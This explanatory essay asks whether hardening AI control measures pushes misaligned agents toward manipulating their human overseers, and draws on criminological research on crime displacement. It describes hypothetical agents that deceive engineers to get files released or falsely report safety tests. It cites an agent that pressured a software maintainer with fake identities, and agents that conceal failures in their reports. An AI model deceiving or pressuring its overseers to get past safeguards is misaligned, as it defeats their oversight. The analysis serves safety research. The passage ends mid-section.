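# Do stronger safeguards on AI models push misaligned ones toward manipulating their human overseers?

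## What would it mean for an AI's attacks to shift from machines to people?

Criminologists call it displacement when a preventive measure closes one opportunity for crime and offenders find another. A burglar who finds new locks on one street may try the next street or start robbing pedestrians. Something similar might happen with AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help by creating files, running code or acting on the web. Developers put technical barriers around their agents in case the underlying model has aims that nobody intended. If the barriers get stronger, such a model might achieve less, or it might target the people who can lift them.

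### Misaligned models and control measures

A misaligned AI model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A model may also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

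Neither case involves malice. A model's "aims" are the results its actions tend toward across varied circumstances, whether or not the model is conscious. To keep pursuing such a result, a misaligned model might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown.

Control measures are safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned, whereas alignment training tries to give the model the right aims. Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Limited permissions give the agent only the access its task requires, so it may be able to read a database but not delete from it. Monitoring checks the agent's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity, usually with automatic filters or a second AI model, and blocks or reports anything that looks harmful. Human review has a person decide whether certain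 actions can go ahead, or examine them afterwards.

### Why a person remains

The last of these measures needs an overseer, a person who can stop or permit an AI agent's actions by approving them, reviewing them or intervening. The overseer may be a security engineer at the company that built the model, but does not have to be a specialist. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their users for approval as they work, so whoever gives an agent its task also has to supervise it.

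Safeguards cannot simply replace human overseers, because a barrier without exceptions would also stop legitimate work. An agent that repairs a company's payment software must be able to change that software, and somebody has to decide when to open the sandbox, whether to widen a permission and whether an alarm was false. Software can make many of these decisions, but the weightiest tend to stay with people, partly because regulators want them there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a Singapore government framework that names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries the user has set. It also cites the EU's AI Act, under which the people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to disregard and override the output.

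As a result, many of the actions a misaligned model would have most reason to take require a person's approval. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's Operator, an agent for web tasks, which declines some high-risk operations entirely instead of asking the user to approve them. Even then, someone at OpenAI can presumably change the setting.

People at the leading AI companies review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other AI agents have made a first pass, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). A misaligned model therefore has less contact with people it could mislead, but the people who make the decisions know less at first hand and rely more on accounts written by AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures.

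Manipulation means getting a person to decide as one wants through deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses of judgement, rather than through good reasons. A misleading account is not manipulation if it is simply a mistake. An agent that asks for wider access and truthfully explains why the task needs it is not manipulating its overseer either, even if the overseer agrees and later regrets it. But reporting a safety test it never ran, in order to get its work released, is manipulation. A summary that is true in every sentence but omits the one fact that would have worried the overseer is a less clear case. It counts as deception if the omission serves to win approval.

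### The hypothesis

Hardening means making a target more difficult or riskier to attack. A better lock hardens a door, and a tighter sandbox hardens the computer system around an agent. The hypothesis is that hardening the technical measures raises the rate at which a misaligned model tries to manipulate its overseers, above what that rate would have been without the hardening. Write M(weak) for the number of such attempts per thousand tasks behind weak technical measures, and M(strong) for the number behind strong ones. The hypothesis is then

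M(strong) > M(weak),

where the model, the tasks, the overseers and the number of approvals they must give are the same on both sides.

The last condition matters because newer models may be more persuasive than older ones, so a rise in manipulation from one year to the next could have nothing to do with the sandbox. New safeguards also often bring new approval requests, and each request gives a model another chance to mislead someone. If manipulation rises because of these added requests rather than a blocked route, the remedy would be to ask people for approval less often.

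The proportion of attacks aimed at people can also be misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 technical attacks and 10 attempts at manipulation in a thousand tasks, and hardening cuts the technical attacks to 20 while the attempts at manipulation stay at 10. The share of attacks aimed at people rises from one in eleven to one in three. A security team that looked only at that share might well conclude that the model had shifted to attacking the staff, even though it tries to manipulate them no more often than before.

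Evidence that AI models can manipulate people does not establish that stronger safeguards push misaligned models to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which an AI agent being tested invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The testers had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the attempt did not follow any strengthening of the safeguards. It shows that the agent had the capability to attempt manipulation, and a willingness of sorts to use it, under permissive conditions.

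Human fallibility is also a separate matter. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. An overseer in that state may approve a harmful action that the agent has described honestly. This is a serious weakness in human review, but it involves no manipulation. Both weaker claims could be true even if M(strong) and M(weak) were equal. For example, a model that can persuade people with little effort might try to do so just as often under weak safeguards as under strong ones.

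The hypothesis concerns a model that pursues its own aim from inside an organisation, while doing work the organisation assigned to it and writing some of the reports its overseers read. This differs from fraud in which people outside the organisation use AI as a tool for social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving up access or information.

Prompt injection is an awkward intermediate case, in which an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent will read. If the hijacked agent then deceives its overseer, the deception serves the outsider's aim, and keeping the instructions out would prevent it. How human fraudsters respond when a bank improves its security is useful evidence about how displacement works, but only by analogy.

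### Six ways for crime to move

Criminologists usually distinguish five or six types of displacement. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, an encyclopedia entry, traces five of them to Thomas Reppetto, who listed them in the 1970s, and the sixth to Robert Barr and Ken Pease. A pickpocket can illustrate them all, and EUCPN's *Mythbuster* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network, takes one through the first five:

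- Place: after a campaign against theft at the railway station, the pickpocket moves to a busy bus station.
- Time: the pickpocket waits until the police patrol has ended.
- Target: universities warn their students, and the pickpocket robs elderly people instead.
- Method: where quiet theft from inattentive travellers no longer works, the pickpocket creates a diversion first.
- Offence: with police in the crowded places, the pickpocket takes up shoplifting.
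- Offender: the pickpocket goes to prison, and somebody else starts to work the station.

Not everyone counts the sixth as displacement. In *Defining Displacement*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it replacement, and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so they can keep offending. This distinction makes sense for AI too. If a developer retires a misaligned model and its successor has the same fault, the developer still has a problem, but neither model has changed its behavior.

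A shift from machines to people fits two entries in this list, tactical displacement and target displacement. Suppose that a misaligned model is trying to send a confidential file out of its sandbox. It first looks for a flaw in the sandbox software. After the developer fixes the flaw, the model falsely tells an engineer that the file holds only test data and asks for its release. The model has switched to another method in pursuit of the same goal, from exploiting software to deceiving a person, which is tactical displacement. Its immediate target has also changed from a program to an engineer, which is target displacement, a switch to another victim or object.

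An agent that shifts from attacking machines to attacking people may still be running on the same computer and working on the same task, so the place has not meaningfully changed. In displacement of place, the model would instead leave the repaired sandbox and try the same technical flaw on another server that nobody had repaired. That is a real concern for security staff, but it does not involve the overseer. A model could also wait for a gap in the monitoring or settle for some other kind of harm, and neither would by itself make a person the target.

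Criminologists have mostly studied whether crime moves to a new place, because that is the easiest kind of displacement to measure. Andresen counted changes of method among the least studied kinds. A finding that burglary seldom moves to nearby streets is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a blocked attacker will start lying.

### None, some, all, or worse

How much a safeguard is worth depends on the degree of displacement. In the invented figures from above, hardening cuts technical attacks from 100 to 20. The possible outcomes differ only in what happens to attempts at manipulation.

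| Outcome | Technical attacks | Attempts at manipulation | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| No displacement | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Partial displacement | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total displacement | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Diffusion of benefits | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Under partial displacement, the shift is smaller than the reduction: there are 80 fewer technical attacks but 40 more attempts at manipulation. Under total displacement, the two are equal, and prevention becomes what Andresen calls a zero-sum game. Under diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, offending falls even where the new measure gives no protection. For example, a model whose code was monitored more closely might also make fewer attempts to mislead people. Which row is most accurate depends on what a blocked attacker would gain and lose by switching. In *Step 12* of a guide for crime analysts,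 the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that displacement of crime is always a threat but far from inevitable.

Counting attempts is not enough, because one attempt may do more damage than another. Displacement is malign when it leads to something more harmful than what the measure prevented. EUCPN gives the example of shops that reduce shoplifting but then suffer more break-ins, or more robberies of their deliveries. An AI's shift from attacking machines to deceiving people could be malign in the same way. A flaw in one sandbox lets an agent out of only that sandbox, but an engineer who believes a false story may have the authority to widen permissions, silence an alarm and release the work all at once.

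In the partial case above, hardening removes 80 technical attacks and adds 40 attempts at manipulation. If both kinds of attempt do the same harm on average, the added attempts offset half the harm prevented by removing the technical attacks. If an attempt on an overseer does twice as much harm, they offset all of it, and if it does three times as much, hardening increases the total harm. This calculation leaves out the benefit that the 20 remaining technical attacks should succeed less often. The average harm of an attempt at manipulation depends on how often overseers give in and how much a single overseer can authorise, so the same amount of displacement could do far more harm at one company than at another with an identical sandbox.

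## Why would a blocked offender switch methods, and why might he give up?

Criminologists have two main accounts of what offenders do when a preventive measure blocks them. On the "hydraulic" view, crime comes from a fixed drive that, like dammed water, flows to another outlet when one closes, which implies that displacement is always total. On the rational choice view, offenders weigh their opportunities, if only roughly, and switch only when the next one is worth its effort and risk, so any degree of displacement is possible, including none.

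### A fixed drive

Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, describe three versions of the hydraulic assumption. In the first, the urge to offend builds up until the offender has to release it. In the second, the drive is so strong that it breaks through any barrier. In the third, a professional criminal or drug addict needs a certain income from crime. The third is the weakest, since borrowed or earned money would meet the same need. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, trace the general idea to theories that attribute crime to the offender's disposition. If those theories are right, changing the setting can alter the pattern of crime but not its volume.

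Criminologists who defend this view at full strength are hard to find. Barnes (1995), in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, looked for defenders and found that the argument came almost entirely from supporters of situational crime prevention, who stated it to refute it. Situational crime prevention means changing the setting so that offending takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. However, Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement: A Review of the Empirical Literature*, complains of critics who dismiss such prevention on the grounds that it only moves crime around, and thinks they argue from ideology. Some practitioners also use the argument.

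The British criminologist Nick Tilley has a thought experiment against the claim that offenders' drives fix the amount of crime. Suppose every lock, alarm and guard disappeared. If the claim were true, there would be as much crime as before, and only the choice of victims would change. Almost everybody would expect crime to rise. If removing security adds crime, then installing it must have prevented some, so the amount isn't fixed. The thought experiment doesn't show how much any single measure prevents. A lock on one door might still send every burglar next door, even if locks on all the doors together prevent many burglaries.

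### A choice among opportunities

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke applied the rational choice view to displacement in 1987. They used the term "choice-structuring properties" for the mix of opportunities, costs and benefits that attracts an offender to one kind of crime. Someone who loses an opportunity will look for another with similar properties, and there may not be one. Felson and Clarke give the example of a casual shoplifter whose supermarket improves its security. The shoplifter will not switch to another supermarket unless it is just as convenient and as good value. He is also very unlikely to start snatching bags of groceries from pensioners.

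In 1980 Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, which made thieves who hadn't brought one easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 that year to about 54,000 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts rose at first but ended lower than they had started. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars and bicycles were less thrilling than motorcycles, that cars were generally more secure, and that bicycles were less useful as transport.

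Explanations like this are easy to think of afterwards. If car thefts had doubled, one could have said that a car is an obvious substitute for a motorcycle. The rational choice view is not much use to people planning a safeguard unless they can use it to predict which offenders will switch, and to what.

*Constraints to Burglary* (Bennett and Wright, 1984) drew on interviews with 128 convicted residential burglars found through custodial institutions in southern England. Legal penalties had little effect on them. Most had not expected to get caught, and they chose houses mainly by whether anyone was home and whether a neighbour or passer-by might see them. Hesseling reports that nearly half said they had never failed to complete a burglary. Of the rest, 43% (perhaps 30 people) had burgled somewhere else, 41% had given up, at least for the time being, and 16% said it depended on the circumstances.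 Some took a failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Bennett and Wright counted a burglar as displaced only if the replacement burglary would normally come on the same day, so one who went home and tried again the next week would not count. Barnes notes that another criminologist, Thomas Gabor, thought this limit too narrow. On the other hand, people in custody for burglary are probably more committed than the average offender, so they may switch more readily. Dutch burglars in a similar study were more persistent: 72% of those who had failed to break into a house had chosen another one. Asked what they would do if they could not complete a burglary, 30% said they would find other targets, 36% would turn to other crimes, 25% would change their methods and only 4% would stop altogether. Those answers are much closer to the hydraulic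 view, although the burglars might not do what they said.

### Motivation, familiarity and opportunity

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, whether a blocked offender switches methods depends largely on his motivation, his familiarity with the alternatives, and the presence of other opportunities. These factors predict what human offenders do, and how well they apply to an AI model is a separate question.

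Career criminals are more likely to switch than opportunistic thieves. People who offend for money tend to look for other crimes that pay, while people who offend out of emotion are less likely to continue once the situation has changed. The Center also counts drug addicts, who have a strong and recurring need for money, among the likely switchers, but the evidence on them is mixed. Hesseling describes a study of 30 active, addicted burglars whom a dog, an alarm or a watchful neighbour could put off. Sometimes they found another house, but just as often they shoplifted or got money legally, by borrowing it or selling something they had come by honestly. In the Dutch city of Groningen, researchers judged that about half of the 62 addicts they interviewed were inclined to switch to other crimes.

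An offender who tries something new has more to learn and more to fear, so the further an alternative is from what he knows, the less likely he is to take it up. The American criminologist John Eck called this pattern "familiarity decay". He had physical distance in mind, since a burglar knows the streets around home, work and a favourite pub and is at a disadvantage elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing extends the idea to targets and methods. Most offenders learn their skills from associates and from practice, so a new method that uses those skills is more attractive than one that requires new ones. Even a highly motivated offender needs time to learn, which means less crime in the meantime.

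A case from the London Underground illustrates how much skill can matter. Felson and Clarke recount that after officials modified the ticket machines to stop people paying with fake 50p coins, fake £1 coins appeared. There were always fewer than 3,500 of these a month, compared with almost 95,000 fake 50p coins a month at the height of the earlier problem. Any schoolchild could make the fake 50p coins, but the fake £1 coins required metalworking skill and equipment. They also turned up at stations where fake 50p coins had not been a problem. Most of the original offenders had evidently not switched to the harder method, although the officials thought that their change had merely moved the problem and made it worse. The fake £1 coins were probably made by different people.

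As for opportunity, offenders are more likely to switch when a suitable alternative is nearby, though an outsider may see alternatives that wouldn't work for the offender. A street drug market, for example, needs a place that customers can reach easily and dealers find convenient, and Felson and Clarke point out that most nearby corners lack that combination. Other dealers may already hold the good corners and be ready to fight for them.

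These considerations support the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's advice to crime analysts, which is to predict an offender's response by looking for the easiest change he could make. Gabor suggested that offenders first try the same crime in a new place, then a new method or target, and turn to a different type of crime only as a last resort. Barnes observes that Gabor never fully explained this order, but that it roughly matches how much each change disrupts an offender's habits. If that is right, switching methods is harder than moving to a new place but easier than taking up a different type of crime.

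Barnes infers from familiarity decay that a preventive measure can backfire if it demands only a small adjustment. Offenders can then learn the new method at almost their own pace, and may end up knowing how to commit more kinds of crime than before. A measure that disrupts several habits at once leaves them with nothing familiar to fall back on, so they are more likely to give up. The argument is theoretical, and Barnes offers no data on how quickly offenders learn.

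### What a route is worth

A simple model puts these considerations together. Suppose that an offender can pursue the same goal by a technical route, such as breaking into a system, or by a human route, such as deceiving the person who controls access to it. The value of a route to the offender is

V = pG − E − cP,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from success, E the effort, c the chance of getting caught and P the penalty. Doing nothing is worth zero. Nobody supposes that a burglar does this sum, only that offenders act roughly as if they had. Motivation enters the model mainly through G, familiarity through E and p, and opportunity through whether a second route exists at all.

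In a hypothetical group of 100 offenders, each would gain 100 units from success and lose 100 if caught, with a 10% chance of getting caught on either route. The technical route takes 10 units of effort and succeeds 60% of the time. The human route succeeds 30% of the time, and it takes 12 units of effort for the 40 offenders who have some experience of deceiving people and 25 for the other 60.

| Route | Expected gain (pG) | Effort (E) | Expected penalty (cP) | Value (V) |
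|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, before hardening | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Technical, after hardening | 0 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Human, for the 40 with experience | 30 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Human, for the other 60 | 30 | 25 | 10 | −5 |

Before hardening, all 100 offenders choose the technical route, and 60 succeed. Hardening makes that route worthless. The 40 offenders with experience turn to the human route, which is still worth 8 to them, and 12 of them succeed. The other 60 give up, because trying would be worse for them than doing nothing. Attempts on people rise from 0 to 40, so 40% of the attempts are displaced, but total successes fall from 60 to 12, a drop of 80%.

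In this example, the human route was worth 8 to the 40 offenders all along, but they ignored it because the technical route was worth 40. The fact that offenders have never used a method is therefore poor evidence that they won't use it once their favourite is gone. Whether they do depends on whether it is better than nothing.

The hydraulic view can be put in the same terms. For an offender with an overwhelming drive, doing nothing is worth far less than zero. If it were worth −50, all 100 offenders would try the human route, since even a value of −5 would be better. Every attempt would be displaced, but at a 30% success rate only 30 would succeed instead of 60, so the measure would still halve successes. Successes would stay at 60 only if the offenders kept trying until they had made up the difference, which would take about 200 attempts in total at that rate.

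### How benefits spread

The model also accounts for diffusion of benefits. Offenders act on what they believe about their chances, and a new safeguard in one place can change what they believe about their chances elsewhere. Clarke and Weisburd distinguish two ways this happens, deterrence and discouragement.

Deterrence works through the fear of getting caught. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the cameras had helped catch some vandals. The children apparently concluded that most buses had cameras, or at least could not tell which ones did. When telephone companies in New Jersey introduced a device that displayed the caller's number, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1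 to 2% of customers had the device.

Offenders may be discouraged when a crime takes more effort or brings less reward, even if their risk of arrest is unchanged. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell throughout the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a coin meter, so a random break-in was less likely to be worth the effort.

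In the worked example, either process could stop the 40 offenders who would otherwise switch. If hardening the technical route made them think the chance of getting caught on the human route was 20% instead of 10%, the human route's value to them would fall from 8 to −2. It would fall by the same amount if they came to expect success 20% of the time instead of 30%. In either case, nobody would try the human route, even though nothing had been done to protect it.

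Benefits that rest on a mistaken belief may not last, however. Hesseling describes how New York more than doubled its subway police in 1965 and had the extra officers patrol from 8 in the evening until 4 in the morning. Robberies fell at once, both by day and by night. After about eight months they began to rise again, much faster during the day, when the extra patrols were absent. Discouragement should last longer where it reflects a real change, as on the estate with fewer coin meters. But the evaluators mostly inferred offenders' thinking from the crime figures, and Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that researchers had only ever come across diffusion by accident.

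### When fewer successes do more harm

Robert Barr and Ken Pease proposed the distinction between malign and benign displacement and objected to treating every shift in crime as a failure of prevention. Displacement is benign when the new crimes do less harm than the ones prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives several examples: robbers may turn to petty theft, the same number of crimes may be spread over a larger group instead of falling repeatedly on a few victims, or offenders may leave children and the elderly alone. Displacement can also count as benign when it results in fewer crimes.

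Benign displacement can take offenders from force to deception. Gabor and colleagues, cited by Hesseling, interviewed imprisoned armed robbers, most of whom had switched to another type of crime when they claimed to have given up robbery. They wanted something less violent and dangerous, even if it paid less. For the occasional robbers, fraud seemed ideal. A customer who loses money to fraud is probably better off than a cashier facing a gun. But deception can do more harm than force if the person deceived controls something valuable.

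*Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, advises police to weigh the severity and harm of displaced crime as well as its volume. By volume alone, the displacement in the worked example looks benign, since 12 successes have replaced 60. But suppose a successful technical attack does one unit of harm and a successful deception does k units. Total harm was 60 before hardening and is 12k afterwards, so hardening has made things worse if k is greater than 5.

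The threshold falls if more offenders switch or if those who switch succeed more often. If the 40 learned from practice and succeeded half the time, they would have 20 successes, and the measure would do more harm than good once k passed 3. If all 100 switched, as they would if doing nothing were worth −50, they would have 30 successes and the threshold would be 2. If they kept trying until they had 60 successes again, any extra harm per success would make the measure do more harm than good.

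## How often does blocking one kind of crime produce another?

Since the early 1990s, criminologists have reviewed evaluations of crime prevention measures to see how often crime seemed to move elsewhere. They have generally concluded that displacement is limited, and that the benefits of prevention spread beyond their target about as often as crime does. But most of the evidence is about crime moving to nearby places, with much less about criminals changing their methods, which is the kind of displacement that matters most for AI.

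### From 33 studies to 572 inspections

John Eck, who proposed the idea of familiarity decay, reviewed 33 studies in 1993. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, he found little or no displacement in 30 of them and substantial displacement in the other three (9%). Hesseling reviewed 55 studies the following year. Of these, 22 reported no displacement, including six that reported diffusion of benefits, which implies that the other 33 (60%) reported at least some displacement. The two percentages can both be right because Eck grouped studies that found a little displacement with those that found none.

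Neither of them searched the literature systematically, so the studies they found may not have been representative. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, were more thorough. Of more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, 102 had checked for displacement or diffusion. One evaluation might check several things, such as burglary in the next street and car theft in the same street, and the review counted each check as one "inspection". Of 572 inspections, 146 (26%) showed signs of displacement and 152 (27%) showed signs of diffusion. They concluded that displacement is the exception, and that when it does occur, it tends to be smaller than the gain from the intervention.

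The 26% is the share of inspections with results that looked consistent with displacement, not the share of prevented crime that came back. If a measure prevented a thousand thefts and displaced five, the inspection could count as a case of displacement, just as it would if all thousand had moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* describes how two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few included no data to support their reported findings.

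### Changes of method

The reviewers also broke their inspections down by type.

| What might shift | Inspections | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

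Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the row for place. Across the other four rows, 84 of 300 inspections (28%) showed signs of displacement and 52 (17%) showed signs of diffusion. The evidence about neighbouring areas, which made up nearly half of the inspections, is therefore essential to the claim that benefits spread at least as often as crime does.

Evaluators looked for changes of method only 49 times and found signs of one 11 times (22%). These checks were not independent, because one evaluation could contribute several. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 36%. If they carried only as much information as 25 independent checks, it would run from about 10% to 42%. Both ranges include the 23% for changes of location, so the review does not establish that offenders change methods less often than locations.

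Selective checking could also bias the figure. Evaluators are more likely to check for new methods after hearing that burglars have started to use the front door, which would push the figure up. But few of these evaluations had a design that could reliably detect a change of method, which would push it down. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The figure for method is probably a better guide than the 33% for targets, though it rests on little evidence. A model that turned from exploiting software to manipulating an engineer would be changing both its target and its method. In these evaluations, target displacement usually meant that offenders moved from protected victims to similar unprotected ones. A burglar who moves from a house with new locks to one without them, for example, can go on burgling in the same way.

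A more recent review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covered peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it. That is about twice the 2009 rate, but CREST counted studies, whereas the earlier review counted individual checks within them. A study that found displacement in one of ten checks would count as a positive in the CREST review, but as one positive out of ten in the earlier one.

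Again, most of the findings (28 studies) were about place. Only three studies found a change of method, two after householders fitted better door security and one after protection against pirates increased. One found a change of target, from homes to commercial premises, after a scheme to mark household property. CREST also mentions one case of new offenders. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, employees of port companies and government agencies became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards. This could equally be a change of method by the traffickers, who now relied on insiders. It resembles the shift that matters for AI more closely than anything else in the review, but it is only one case, and CREST gives no figure for how much trafficking moved to the new method.

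CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion (91%) found it. However, more studies found displacement (38) than diffusion. If researchers tend to discuss diffusion mainly when they have noticed some, the 91% rate is weak evidence of how common it is.

### How much of the crime comes back

To estimate the size of displacement, evaluators often use the weighted displacement quotient. It compares three areas: the treated area, where the measure is in force; a buffer area, usually around the treated one, where displaced crime seems most likely to go; and a control area that the measure should not affect. Write T, B and C for the number of crimes in each, with 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after. The formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement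 and Diffusion* is then

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀).

The first bracket is the change in the buffer area relative to the control area, and the second is the change in the treated area relative to the control area.

Suppose burglaries in the treated area fall from 100 to 60 and burglaries in the buffer area rise from 50 to 60, while the control area stays at 200. The first bracket is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05. The second is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20. The quotient is −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented crime reappeared. The measure prevented 40 burglaries in the treated area and 10 reappeared in the buffer area, for a net reduction of 30.

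The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* classifies a quotient between 0 and −1 as partial displacement. Below −1, the displaced crime exceeds the reduction in the treated area. A positive quotient means diffusion of benefits only if the treated area improved, because the quotient is also positive when crime rises in both the treated and buffer areas relative to the control area.

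The quotient depends heavily on the control area. With the same counts in the treated and buffer areas, but a citywide fall in burglary that takes the control area from 200 to 160, the treated area would have fallen from 100 to 80 anyway. The measure therefore prevented only 20 burglaries. The buffer area would have fallen from 50 to 40, so 20 of its 60 burglaries are extra. The quotient is now −1, which means total displacement.

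An evaluation can also overstate how much crime a measure prevented if displaced crime moves into the control area. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in the treated area and rises from 100 to 110 in the area next to it. An evaluator who used the adjacent area as the control would infer that crime in the treated area would also have risen to 110, and that the measure therefore prevented 35 crimes. If the 10 extra crimes had moved there from the treated area, the net reduction would be only 15.

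The quotient also comes without a margin of error. In the burglary example, if burglaries occur independently of each other, chance could easily move the buffer area's count by 20 between years. The rise from 50 to 60 could therefore be due to chance, although the fall from 100 to 60 is too large for that. Even if the fall is exact, the true quotient could be anywhere from about +0.25, a modest diffusion of benefits, to about −0.75, a loss of three quarters of the gain.

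Guerette and Bowers had enough data for this kind of analysis in only 13 of their 102 evaluations, and only for crime that moved to another place. Their finding that displacement tends to be smaller than the gain therefore comes from those 13 evaluations. For changes of method, they knew how often displacement was detected but had no comparable estimate of its size.

The Center recommends the formula for any form of displacement, not only geographic displacement, as long as the comparison groups are suitable. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate partial displacement, hardening cut technical attacks from 100 to 20, while manipulation attempts rose from 10 to 50. With a steady control group, such as the same model doing the same tasks without the hardening, the quotient would be −0.5. The quotient doesn't account for differences in how harmful the attempts are.

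### More police on fewer streets

Much of the evidence since 2009 comes from policing, which Guerette and Bowers mostly left out. Police forces often concentrate on "hot spots", small places with a lot of crime, such as a street corner or a block. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, combined 65 studies, including 27 randomised trials, and found a small average reduction in crime at the hot spots themselves.

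Forty tests also estimated the effect on crime nearby, usually within a block or two. The results leaned toward diffusion in 29 tests and toward displacement in 11. On average, crime in the surrounding areas fell by 0.086 standard deviations relative to the comparison areas, a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance. Only one test, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, showed statistically significant displacement on its own, and those patrols still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

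These averages combine crimes that may behave differently. When police in Newark, New Jersey, concentrated officers on one stretch of streets, assaults and shootings also fell in the adjoining blocks and at hours when the operation was not running. Robbery seemed to move to those blocks and hours. In Camden, also in New Jersey, a seven-week increase in patrols apparently reduced violence, burglary and drug crime in the surrounding blocks, but vehicle crime shifted into them.

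Other reviews found similar results. A 2011 review that Braga and colleagues cite in support identified 44 studies of geographically focused policing and pooled 16 of them. Diffusion was again at least as likely as displacement. In problem-oriented policing, officers look for the cause of a recurring problem and design a response to it. This often involves changing the setting, so it is closer to hardening than extra patrols are. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) included 34 studies, but only eight had usable data on displacement, and seven of those leaned toward diffusion. The average effect was statistically significant when the reviewers combined all the outcomes from each study, but not when they used only the smallest effect from each.

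Displacement was also uncommon in studies of measures covering larger areas, which help address the possibility that offenders move further than a block or two. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of such measures, found 43 relevant studies and could pool 20 of them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also cites an evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, which covered 383 buffer zones. Crime appeared to move into 2% of the zones and to fall along with the treated area in 23%, while the rest showed neither pattern. At most 5% of the zones showed signs that offenders had turned to other types of crime.

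The agreement among these reviews is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent, because several include the same studies and some of the reviewers had also run the trials. Braga acknowledges in his declaration of interest that he might find it uncomfortable to report findings contradicting his own earlier experiments. These overlaps are no reason to dismiss the reviews, but they make evidence from researchers outside this group more valuable.

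### Jersey City and Bogotá

Most evaluators look for displacement as an afterthought, if at all. David Weisburd and colleagues' 2006 study in Jersey City, New Jersey, was designed to look for it directly. Police worked intensively for six months on one area of street prostitution and one drug market. Braga and colleagues report that incidents fell by 45% at the prostitution site and 58% at the drug site. Incidents also fell in the surrounding one or two blocks. An ethnographer's observations and interviews with arrested offenders gave no sign that people had moved their business there. Some offenders said other places were too risky because other offenders controlled them.

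This is good evidence about two places, and the interviews make it more convincing than crime figures alone would be. However, sex workers and drug dealers, unlike burglars, depend on places their customers know. The researchers had planned to include a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because the police had done too little there for a useful test.

A much larger experiment in Bogotá had a less reassuring result. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets (lengths of road between two intersections) to eight months of extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. The 756 streets with extra patrols got about 77 more minutes of police time a day, on top of the usual 92. The city hired no additional officers; those on duty spent more of their time on the chosen streets.

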